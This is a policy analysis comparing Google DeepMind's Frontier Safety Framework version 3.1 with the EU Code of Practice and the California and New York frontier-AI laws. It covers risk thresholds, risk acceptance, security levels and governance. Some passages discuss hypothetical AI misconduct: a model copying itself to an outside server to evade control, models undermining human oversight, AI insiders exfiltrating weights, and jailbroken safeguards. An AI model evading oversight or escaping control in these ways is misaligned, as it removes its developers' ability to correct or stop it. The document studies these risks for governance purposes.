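New York originally used a different term, "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by CBRN weapons or by a model acting unsupervised in a way that would amount to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced this with California's term.

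The new wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost exactly, including the exclusions and the rule on shares. It broadens the original by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50 and making evasion of control a separate cause, but narrows it by shortening the list of crimes and requiring the harm to come from a single incident.

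### The domains side by side

In the table, every entry for the states also depends on the casualty or damage figure.

| Domain | Google's framework, version 3.1 | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Covered, with levels for severe and significant harm | Covered, including accidents | Covered if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon |
| Cyber | Covered for severe harm: help with high-impact attacks | Covered: large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Covered mainly where the model attacks without meaningful human supervision |
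| Harmful manipulation | Covered for severe harm, on an exploratory basis | Covered | No separate cause; fraud by an unsupervised model may qualify as theft |
| Machine learning research and loss of control | Covered: faster or automated AI research, and the undermining of human control | Covered as loss of control, including through models that improve AI | Evading control is a listed cause; automating research is not |
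| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | No separate domain | Not a specified risk, but possible under safety or public security | Covered |
| Rights, mental health, the environment and similar concerns | No capability levels | Signatories must consider them | No separate cause |

Google and the two states treat cyber risk very differently. Google's cyber CCL concerns the help a model gives to attackers. Under the California and New York laws, a model's help with a CBRN weapon is enough to count, but a cyberattack counts under the second cause only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal used a model to find weaknesses and write malicious code but directed every stage of the attack himself, the attack would fall outside that cause, however much damage it did.

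Many real attacks could fall between these extremes. For example, someone might choose a target and leave an AI agent to do the rest. Neither legislature defined "meaningful", so a court would have to decide whether choosing the target was enough human involvement to take the attack outside the definition. A prosecutor might argue instead that a jailbroken model had evaded its developer's control. This argument seems weak, because the statutes refer to something the model does, and here the attacker removed the restrictions.

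The texts also differ on research automation. Google's acceleration CCL applies once a model has made AI progress substantially faster than before, even if nobody has been hurt. The European Commission text comes close to this by listing the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Under the state laws, such a model matters only if it creates a foreseeable risk of large-scale harm through one of the listed causes.

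### Four hard cases

These definitions all concern what a model might do, while the cases below are events that have already happened. An event that causes less harm than a statutory threshold can still be good evidence that the model poses a greater risk.

#### A manipulation campaign with no deaths

If AI-run accounts persuaded millions of people of falsehoods before an election, this would fit the EU definition of systemic risk best. The Code's description of harmful manipulation covers the targeting of large populations and lists democratic processes among the things it could undermine.

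The model might also reach Google's manipulation CCL, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. Google would have to decide whether harm without deaths can be severe. It hasn't ruled this out, but it also hasn't listed which contexts count as high-stakes. If Google judged the harm to be only significant, no level would apply, because manipulation has no TCL.

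The campaign doesn't meet the American definition because it causes no deaths, serious injuries or loss of property. Goodwin notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate concerns such as misinformation. Financial damage might not change the result. If the accounts spread rumours that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the rule on shares would exclude the loss. If an unsupervised model tricked people into handing over more than $1 billion, that could count as theft by false pretence, provided the whole fraud was a single incident.

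#### A cyberattack costing $600 million

The Code sets no minimum cost, so this attack would probably fall within the EU definition if it were large and sophisticated. An attack on a power grid would easily fit the definition. A simple theft from one company might not, even if it cost the same amount.

Under Google's framework, the answer depends on whether $600 million counts as severe harm. If Google set the threshold at $1 billion, a model that could help with attacks of this size, but no larger, would not reach any cyber level, because the framework has no cyber TCL.

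The damage is $400 million below the $1 billion threshold in California and New York. The attack could still qualify if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, for example by cutting power to hospitals, and if one of the listed causes applied. The threshold covers damage to or loss of property, but the statutes don't specify whether lost sales or the cost of repair crews count. An attack with a reported cost above $1 billion might therefore fall below it.

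But a model that has done $600 million of damage on its own could plausibly do more against a larger target. Even if the attack did not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophe, it would make a catastrophic risk much easier to foresee.

#### An attack that kills 30 people

If the attackers used a chemical weapon that a model helped them make, the case falls under both Google's CBRN domain and the Code's CBRN risk, which has no minimum number of deaths. Thirty deaths must be at least significant in any ordinary sense, so a model that gives this kind of help to attackers with low or medium resources should reach the TCL, and possibly the CCL. Google requires a safety case only at the CCL.

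In California and New York, 30 deaths alone would not meet the threshold. But the threshold appears to combine deaths and serious injuries, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries, 51 in total, would meet it. The model must also have given the attackers expert-level help beyond what they could have found in a textbook.

If the attackers had used an ordinary bomb, the case would match none of Google's four domains. It would also match none of the causes in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because humans were in charge. A signatory to the Code might still have to consider it as a risk to public security.

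#### A model that evades control and harms nobody

Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and staff find and delete the copy before it does anything. The Code's loss-of-control risk concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so the escape is direct evidence of that risk. The fact that nobody was injured affects how severe the risk is, but it is still a loss-of-control risk.

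Google's relevant level is the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. If a model actually escaped, Google could hardly rule out that it significantly undermines human control. The escape would not by itself bring the model to a CCL, because both CCLs in this domain depend on the model's effect on AI research. Google expects misalignment to reach a severe scale only at those higher levels of research ability.

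Under the American definition, the escape is not a catastrophe, because the model has done one of the listed things but caused none of the required harm. It may still reveal a catastrophic risk if the same behaviour could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Both states also have separate reporting rules for some kinds of deception by a model, which apply even when nobody is hurt.

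### Can an undefined "severe" match a statute with numbers?

One objection to Google's approach is that it leaves "severe harm" undefined, so the term can't be compared with SB 53's numerical definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Google's published text is compatible with severe harm starting at ten deaths, which would make its framework stricter than the law. It is also compatible with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, in which case a model that could contribute to 60 deaths might stay below every CCL while posing a catastrophic risk under California law.

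Google could reply that it sets capability levels before any harm occurs. Its staff can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but the results don't show how many people would die, because that depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well others respond. California and New York allow this approach by letting developers choose their own thresholds, and the Code requires tiers based on capabilities for the four specified risks. The Code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

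This is a good reason not to attach a death toll to each test, but a weaker reason to leave "severe" undefined. To set a CCL, Google first works out how a model could lead to severe harm, so it must already have some idea of how much harm counts as severe. The Code's examples of risk estimates include ranges of probability and of damage in euros, which shows that its drafters thought numbers could be useful before an accident as well as after one.

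Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" makes the problem harder. Expected harm usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, and another raises the chance of an attack that kills 40 people by 25 percentage points. Each adds ten expected deaths a year:

- 0.001 × 10,000 = 10
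- 0.25 × 40 = 10

Google might treat the two models alike if it considers total expected harm, or differently if it counts only attacks that would be severe on their own. In California, the size of a single incident matters. The first attack far exceeds the casualty threshold, though a court might ask whether such a small increase in probability is "material". The second falls short unless it also seriously injures at least 11 people.

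The missing definition probably matters least for CBRN, where the TCL should catch many harms that Google doesn't consider severe. It matters more for cyberattacks, which have no such lower level. Google could close much of the gap by stating that severe harm includes any harm large enough to meet the American figures. It could do this without changing its tests or predicting how many deaths a particular model would cause. SB 53 doesn't expressly require such a statement, but without one, the public and regulators can't tell from the framework alone whether Google's CCLs cover everything that California and New York call catastrophic.

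## Capability levels measured against the EU rules for accepting risk

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document on how they meet their duties under SB 53 and the EU rules. Google does not appear to have published one, which Frontier Risk tentatively welcomes. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework is therefore the best public evidence of how Google intends to keep the promises in the Code's safety and security chapter.

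The AI Office receives the complete framework, while the public may get only a summary. "Absent" in the table below therefore means that Google's published text lacks the item. Google may still do it, or may have described it to the AI Office in confidence.

### The duties in order

| Duty in the Code | Version 3.1 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and justify the points at which lighter tests take place | Partly matched | Google tests new versions after each "post-training run" but does not explain the choice |
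| Estimate when a model will reach a higher risk tier | Absent | Google gives no dates or probabilities |
| Review the framework, and the company's adherence to it, every year | Matched | Google promises both "at least once a year" |
| Identify risks and develop scenarios | Partly matched | Google has scenarios for its four domains but lists no other risks it considered |
| Gather information that does not depend on the model | Matched | Google reviews "model-independent information" as appropriate |
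| Test the model's full abilities | Matched | Google adds tools and computing power that real users might have |
| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Partly matched | Google considers both but sets no scale or format |
| Use independent external evaluators | Partly matched | Google involves outside experts "as needed" |
| Set measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Partly matched | Terms such as "sufficient uplift" have no stated measure |
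| Judge the overall risk of the model | Absent | Google decides domain by domain |
| Include a safety margin | Partly matched | Alert thresholds provide one below a CCL, but Google states none for residual risk |
| Develop, release or use a model only if its risk is acceptable | Partly matched | For misuse, Google requires a finding on deployment safeguards "only for external deployment" |
| Apply safeguards that withstand attack | Matched | Google tests them with red teams and patches jailbreaks |
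| Set a security goal | Partly matched | Google recommends security levels only for models at a CCL |
| Allocate responsibility for risk | Partly matched | Google says it has done so but names no role or body |
| Provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Absent | Google does not discuss either |

Google comes closest to the Code on testing. The Code requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Google accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into this than its own assessors do, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for machine learning R&D, where it doesn't expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does, so it may also judge a model by how much Google's own research has sped up.

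Model-independent information means evidence such as incident records, forecasts, expert interviews and studies of what competing models can do. Google names only a few sources, including its internal lists of risks and outside research. This probably satisfies the Code, because the Code offers its longer list as examples.

The Code is much firmer than version 3.1 on external evaluators. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and says evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. A company that searches early and finds nobody qualified can proceed, but it must count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 contains nothing this specific, but in its overview Google promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so it can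 follow the Code without changing its framework.

Google already does more than its framework requires. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its newest frontier model, has a section on independent external safety testing and another on such testing for CBRN risks. But a reader of version 3.1 of the framework could not have known this testing would take place, and nothing in the framework obliges Google to repeat it for the next model.

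Google could easily add the missing timelines and overall risk judgment. The sample policy that METR (2025) drew mainly from the Code has a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". An overall judgment matters because dangers can combine. A model that falls just short of both the cyber and the manipulation CCL could pass under Google's rules, even though a criminal might use both abilities in one attack, deceiving an employee and then breaking into the company's network. Google says it assesses abilities relevant to several domains, such as reasoning and tool use, but it describes no step for assessing the risks together.

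A more serious gap concerns models that Google has not yet released. Under the Code, a company may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if the risk is acceptable, and "use" includes the company's own use. When a Gemini model reaches a misuse level, Google requires adequate security before it continues development, but it doesn't require a finding that the deployment safeguards are adequate until external release. Google's reason is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by staff. That may well be true, but the Code would still require Google to justify it, and version 3.1 covers the point in one short paragraph.

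Google is stricter in the machine learning R&D and misalignment domain, where its reviews also cover high-risk internal uses. Even there, it does not require a finding on deployment safeguards before developing a model further.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to write down in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It must also explain how it will use the tiers and why this will keep the risk acceptable.

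Google has a clear rule that models below all its thresholds pass, because they should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe or significant harm. One can dispute where Google put the thresholds, but Google set the rule before testing and gives a reason for it.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the rule becomes circular. Google accepts the model if safeguards have reduced the residual risk to "an acceptable level", and the "appropriate governance function" decides whether they have. Google DeepMind lists what the reviewers may consider, including how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, what other models can do and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It does not specify how to weigh these factors or what finding would lead the reviewers to reject a model.

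Suppose testers bypass a model's safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts to get serious help with a cyberattack. One group of reviewers might approve the release because 97 attempts failed, while another might refuse because a determined attacker can try 100 times. Both would have followed version 3.1 of the framework. The reviewers would have much less room to disagree if Google had committed beforehand not to release a model when skilled testers could find a repeatable way around its safeguards within a month.

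Google admits that its assessments are often partly subjective. This is fair, because the science is still developing and other developers face the same difficulty. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, describes setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber risks as challenging.

But a standard that involves judgment can still be set in advance. The rule about a repeatable way around the safeguards doesn't include a probability of harm, and reviewers would have to judge what counts as serious help. With that rule, though, they would still know what to look for before they knew the result or how much a delay would cost.

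In version 3.0, Google DeepMind called most CCLs a component of its "risk acceptance criteria". Version 3.1 calls them a component of its "risk acceptance determination". In the Code, criteria are the standards a company sets beforehand and a determination is the decision it makes with them. The new wording therefore suggests a step away from setting standards in advance, though it may only be an edit. Version 3.1 did improve the treatment of misalignment. Version 3.0 had no explicit acceptance criteria for that risk, and Google DeepMind now describes how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable.

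Google also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and may accept weaker security if the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Supporting innovation is one of the Code's objectives, but its rules for accepting risk do not mention a model's benefits. A signatory could argue that benefits count among the "other suitable metrics" the rules allow in the tiers. The more natural reading is that it must show that the risk itself is acceptable, however large the benefits.

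On balance, Google meets the requirement to base tiers on capabilities but only partly meets the requirement to explain how it will use the tiers. Its weakest point is the justification, because Version 3.1 explains why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release but mostly just describes a procedure for a model above them.

### When other companies' safeguards are weak

Google does not consider other companies' models when it decides whether a Gemini model has reached a misuse CCL, but it can consider them afterwards, when it judges how much risk releasing the model would add. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the added risk "is likely low".

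A similar clause lets Google accept a security level below its own recommendation if its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to comparable models. The security clause applies in every domain, but Google lists the comparison of deployment safeguards only for misuse, not for machine learning R&D or misalignment. That makes sense, because a badly behaved Gemini model is no safer when a competitor's model also behaves badly.

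The argument has some force for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing to release another model prevents little harm, and strict safeguards on that model may mainly inconvenience honest users. Google also argues that some precautions have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Google's reason for accepting a risk can disappear because of what competitors do later. For example, a poorly protected model from another company might enable 100 serious attacks a year. Google then releases an equally capable model with somewhat better safeguards. Most criminals stay with the easier model, so Google's release adds only four attacks, for a total of 104. If the other company later fixes its safeguards, the criminals move to Google's model, which then enables 60 attacks a year. Google's safeguards are as good as before, but it can no longer justify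 the risk on the grounds that its release adds few attacks.

Google says it may update its assessments after release, but it does not list a change in a competitor's safeguards as a reason to do so. The Code covers this better, because a signatory must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold, and must update its report if one of them occurs.

Two companies could also each justify keeping weak safeguards by saying the other's were no better. Neither would have to show that the resulting risk was acceptable.

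The Code has its own rules on comparing models, and they work in almost the opposite way. A company can skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk process, with a Model Report at the AI Office. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

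- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the models could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A competitor's model with few safeguards would be a poor reference model, and Google would usually know too little about even a safe one. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know enough about its own models, but to use anyone else's it should have access to everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's weights. Google could therefore use an older Gemini model as a reference, but it could hardly use a closed model from OpenAI.

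The Code's reasoning matches Google's in one place. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because stealing the weaker model would bring little benefit. But this exemption depends on a release that is very hard to reverse, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Google's clause also covers models that a competitor still controls and could protect better later.

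The Code does not forbid Google from considering competitors, and even suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. Google could also argue that the Code concerns risks "stemming from the model", and that harm which would happen anyway does not stem from Gemini. A regulator might accept that argument for a particular release, but it would be harder to accept as a general rule because the Code carefully limits comparisons to models that are already safe.

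This issue matters in practice for cyber risk, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in one of its models. Under version 3.1, such a model would give Google a reason to relax only if Google also found that the public can use it and that its safeguards are weaker.

### Security levels and the Code's security goal

The Code requires each company to define a "security goal" that names the attackers its security should stop. These must include outside groups that do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. The outside groups are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled staff, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves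 to outside systems.

Google's level 2+ addresses the same kinds of attacker, namely insiders and "well-resourced" non-state groups. Its examples of added measures include background checks, dedicated insider risk teams, checks of training data for tampering and 24-hour incident response. The Code also lists several of these security measures.

It is less clear whether level 2+ is strong enough. Google doesn't say how many people or how much money "well-resourced" implies. RAND designed its level 3, not level 2, to stop attackers of roughly the strength described in the Code, so the answer depends on what Google adds to level 2. Google says only that the additional measures "may include" its examples. It also says that it follows RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures in RAND's report, so an outsider can't use that report as a checklist.

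Google recommends security levels 3 and 4 only for models that accelerate or automate AI research. Level 3 may add measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving it. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. Both levels probably protect against more than the minimum set of attackers in the Code. But the Code also requires a company to consider its models' expected abilities when it sets its security goal, so a model that could automate AI research would presumably need a more ambitious goal under the Code too.

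Google recommends a security level only when a model reaches a CCL. For a model at a TCL, security must be "adequate", but Google recommends no specific level. The Code requires a security goal for every model with systemic risk, unless a more capable model is available for download. Google writes that its actual security may commonly exceed its recommendations, and the Code allows companies to phase in measures as models become more capable. Google may therefore meet the Code's goal for all its models, but its framework does not commit it to doing so.

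Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but it recommends only level 2+ security for such a model. Its reasons are that defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation. Under the Code, a state that Google thinks might try to steal the model looks very much like an "expected" attacker. Google could still argue that the risk would be acceptable even if a state succeeded, but it would need to show that defenders could adapt quickly enough. Version 3.1 treats this as possible but does not demonstrate it.

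The Code is also less flexible than Google's framework, since a company may replace a listed security measure only with one that achieves the same objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying of the weights. Google allows itself to depart from its recommended level on the grounds that competitors do no better. For level 4, it adds that the recommendation "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". A signatory to the Code can't make its security goal depend on whether its competitors have one.

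### A hypothetical Gemini model crosses both cyber thresholds

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the cyber CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. Suppose Google is preparing a more capable Gemini model for release in the EU.

Google's early warning evaluations show that the model can find and exploit software flaws well enough to cross the alert threshold. Google must now draw up a response plan, which could strengthen safeguards or, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical capability level (CCL), raise the alert threshold.

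If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, the Code also requires it to take suitable measures before it proceeds. Google could still move its alert threshold, but it would have to show that the remaining safety margin was large enough. The margin must allow for further improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that might fail. Google should also revise its estimate of when a model will reach the next tier.

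Suppose Google runs more tests and can't tell whether the model has reached the CCL. Version 3.1 has rules for a model that has reached the level and for one that hasn't, but none for this case. The case is realistic. The commentator thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the frontier safety summary for Google's newest model "cannot rule out various thresholds". The Code's safety margin suggests treating the level as reached, since a margin is meant to cover this kind of uncertainty. Google could do the same without contradicting its framework.

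If Google concludes that the model has reached the critical capability level, its governance function must accept a safety case before a general release. Google must also either raise security to level 2+ or find it adequate on other grounds. In the safety case, Google might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring catches most of those it doesn't refuse, and that comparable models are already public.

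Under the Code, independent evaluators would normally test the model too, because Google could not plausibly claim it was as safe as an older, less capable one. Google would have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, judge the model's overall risk and send its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. It would also have to decide that continuing to develop the model and using it internally were acceptable. Version 3.1 doesn't require that decision for cyber misuse, beyond its condition on security.

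The framework's only cyber CCL is "cyber uplift level 1", but the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Once a model reaches level 1, Google would also have to amend the framework to define a level 2 and the safeguards required there.

Google could first offer the model to a small group of security specialists. It has done this with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google is giving trusted cyber defenders and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails, while other customers must wait for a later release with stronger protections.

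Version 3.1 favours this kind of release, since a small private deployment may carry much less risk. Google may omit the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the residual risk. The Code also counts staged access as a safeguard. But its definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no protections, so Google would have to assess the unguarded version, which a thief could misuse without a jailbreak, as well as the public one.

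**Someone defeats the safeguards after release.** Suppose a researcher publishes a reliable way around the safeguards a few months after the general release. Google's framework provides for monitoring after release, and Google may update the safety case and submit material changes for review. The framework does not specify when Google would withdraw a model, though Google could choose to do so. The Code would require Google to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if nothing less would keep the risk acceptable, and then to repeat the risk assessment with better safeguards.

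### Criticism of the governance section

Much of this example depends on the "appropriate governance function", about which Google reveals almost nothing. Frontier Risk, a newsletter by researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the governance section does not explain who makes which decisions, how staff can escalate a concern, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

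The post gives its author's view, not GovAI's official position. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter, commented on an earlier draft, but the post doesn't represent the drafters' judgment of Google.

Google's approach to external review draws similar criticism. Google does not say when it would consult outsiders, what part they would play or what information they would receive. Frontier Risk contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

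The Code shows what a fuller answer might look like. A company meets its duty on responsibilities if, as appropriate to the risk, it does the following:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees the management of systemic risk.
- Executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one executive with no responsibility for research or products supports and monitors this work.
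- Another suitable person or group, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the system works and reports to the board or independent body.

Separating the second and third roles matters because an executive who needs to launch a product has a reason to find its risks acceptable. Version 3.1 states that Google has "clearly defined" responsibilities at all levels, but a reader can't tell whether anyone outside the product and research teams has the power to stop a release.

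Google has a reasonable defence. The four-part arrangement is only one way to comply, and the Code lets companies adapt responsibilities to their own structure. For many measures, a framework needs only a "high-level description". Google may have described its committees to the AI Office in detail, and publishing some details of its security and testing would help attackers or competitors. Fixed rules might also become outdated quickly. A requirement to consult a particular type of expert, for example, could be useless for a danger nobody foresaw.

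This defence works better for external testing than for governance. Google may not know a year in advance which evaluators it will need, and it can describe their work afterwards, as it has begun to do with Argon. But naming the committee that approves releases and explaining what happens when reviewers disagree wouldn't reveal trade secrets or help anyone steal a model. Google could add both in a paragraph and keep the flexibility it needs over tests and safeguards.

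Confidential detail also helps only if the AI Office has time to examine it. The chairs of the drafting group saw this problem in July 2025, when they supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people (statement reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), but only about 40 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. If they cannot examine every framework closely, the published version matters more, because outside researchers have nothing else to check.

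## The framework as the document California and New York require

Under the EU Code, Google gives the AI Office its complete framework and may show the public a summary. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, implement it, comply with it and publish the framework itself. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law's copy of the relevant part of the act, allows the developer to redact passages only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

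Google marks no redactions in the 20-page version 3.1. If the document omits a topic on the statute's list, Google can't respond that a regulator has the details in confidence, as it could under the EU Code of Practice.

The statute is much less strict about how good a framework must be. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, but the text sets no minimum level of detail for any of them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged this when it described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces as it puts the law into practice.

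As the study's title suggests, California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) disputes that last point, arguing that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism seems right about the contents of frameworks. SB 53 does not require any agency to approve a framework or compare it with the ten topics, so any such review is voluntary.

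### Version 3.1 against the ten topics

In the table, "covered" means Google describes a method in enough detail for a reader to compare it with what Google later does. "Partly" means Google addresses only some of the topic, or says it has a process but does not describe it. The numbers refer to sections of version 3.1.

| What the framework must describe | Where Google deals with it | Score | Reason |
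|---|---|---|---|
| Use of national standards, international standards and industry best practice | Overview, 2.1.1, 5.1 | Partly | Google uses RAND's security levels and cites other companies' policies, but names no national or international standard |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | 1.2, 1.3.2, 2.2, 3.2 | Covered | Google defines CCLs and TCLs and explains how it tests for them |
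| Mitigations based on the assessments | 1.3.3, 2.1, 3.1 | Covered | Reaching a level leads to safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | 1.3.5, 2.1.2, 3.1.2 | Partly | Google reviews external releases, but internal uses only if they are "high-risk" |
| Third parties to assess risks and mitigations | 1.2, 1.3.2, 1.3.3 | Partly | Google involves outside experts "as needed" and says little about outsiders testing its safeguards |
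| Updates, and when a modified model needs new disclosures | 1.3.2, 5.1 | Covered | Google sets a yearly review, a trigger for earlier ones and a test for substantial modification |
| Security of unreleased weights | 2.1.1, 3.1.1 | Covered | Google describes graded protection against insiders and outsiders |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | 1.3.2, 2.1.2, 3.1.2 | Barely | Google mentions incidents but describes no procedure for them |
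| Internal governance | 4.1 | Partly | Google reports that responsibilities and escalation procedures exist, but names nobody |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | 3.1.2, 3.2.1 | Covered | Google assesses models that might get round its oversight, including their use inside the company |

Google does best on the topics its framework was built around. SB 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", and CCLs and TCLs fit that description exactly. The remaining doubt is that Google doesn't define "severe" harm, so nobody can confirm that the thresholds cover every risk that California calls catastrophic.

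The framework's wording comes closest to the statute's on modified models. California lets the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but requires it to explain how it decides. Google DeepMind's published framework does this with its two-part test for reassessing a new version, and section 1.3.2 uses the term "substantial modification". Suppose an update makes Gemini far better at writing code, but Google sees no effect on its reasons for accepting the model's risk. On the natural reading of the test, the update is not a substantial modification, and Google would owe no new transparency report.

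Standards are an easier topic, but Google's answer is oddly weak. Its main reference is RAND's scale for protecting model weights, and Google quotes RAND's warning that the scale's benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU Code, names two better candidates, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the American standards agency). OpenAI claims only that these inform its approach, which commits it to very little, but a reader can at least look them up.

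#### Use inside the company

Two of the ten topics concern models that Google uses internally, and Google handles one much better than the other. The statute requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The stealth and situational awareness TCL covers the same danger in nearly the same words. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the misalignment risk, taking high-risk internal uses into account. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

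The framework is weaker on the decision to start using a model internally. California requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively". Google bases its review on the purpose of the use rather than the amount. It reviews internal uses that could enable severe threats, such as automating AI research and building internal security infrastructure. If tens of thousands of Google employees used an unreleased Gemini model for ordinary office work, the use would be extensive but probably not high-risk, and version 3.1 describes no review for it.

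Google promises a critical capability assessment before a model's first external release, but the model could be in use inside Google for months before then. Google says that it manages risk "as appropriate, throughout the model development process", so it may well test such a model earlier. However, it hasn't committed to doing so before extensive internal use begins.

#### Outsiders, incidents and governance

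The statute gives third parties a role in assessing both the potential for catastrophic risk and whether the mitigations work. Google covers the first assessment reasonably well. Outside experts may help it judge how close a model is to a threshold, and it may consult external evaluations. For the second, the only clear role for outsiders in version 3.1 is the bug bounty, which rewards people who find and report flaws. OpenAI's commitment is no firmer, since it "may" seek outside input, but it lists stress tests of its safeguards among the things outsiders might do.

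The framework covers incidents less well than any other topic. Google never uses the term "critical safety incident" in version 3.1. It says it "strive[s] to learn" from what it finds after release, including from how it handles incidents in its risk domains, and that it may revise a safety case if an incident warrants it. It lists round-the-clock incident response as an example of a security measure at level 2+. The framework doesn't explain how an employee would report an incident, who would decide how serious it was, or what would happen next.

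OpenAI's account of how it responds to incidents takes up about two pages. Reports can come from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI then rates the severity, tells the relevant teams, contains the problem, looks for its cause and works out whether any law requires a report. The account is not very revealing, but it does describe a process, which version 3.1 of Google's framework does not. Google almost certainly has such a process, since it runs one of the world's largest computing infrastructures, and SB 53 requires Google to describe it.

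On governance, OpenAI identifies the company in its group responsible for complying with SB 53, the officers who can propose changes to the framework, and the board committee that oversees material changes. Google's section 4.1 has nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

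Google's coverage of nine of the topics probably doesn't violate the statute. Google can argue that even a sentence or two describes how it "approaches" a topic, and the statute gives a court little basis for demanding more. That argument is strained for incidents, because the statute requires Google to cover identifying and responding to them, and Google mostly describes what it might learn afterwards.

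### Which document counts as Google's

Google does not appear to have publicly named any document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Its website seems to have no California page that does so, and version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework does not identify itself as that document. This is not a breach, but it means that readers have to infer which document serves as the framework.

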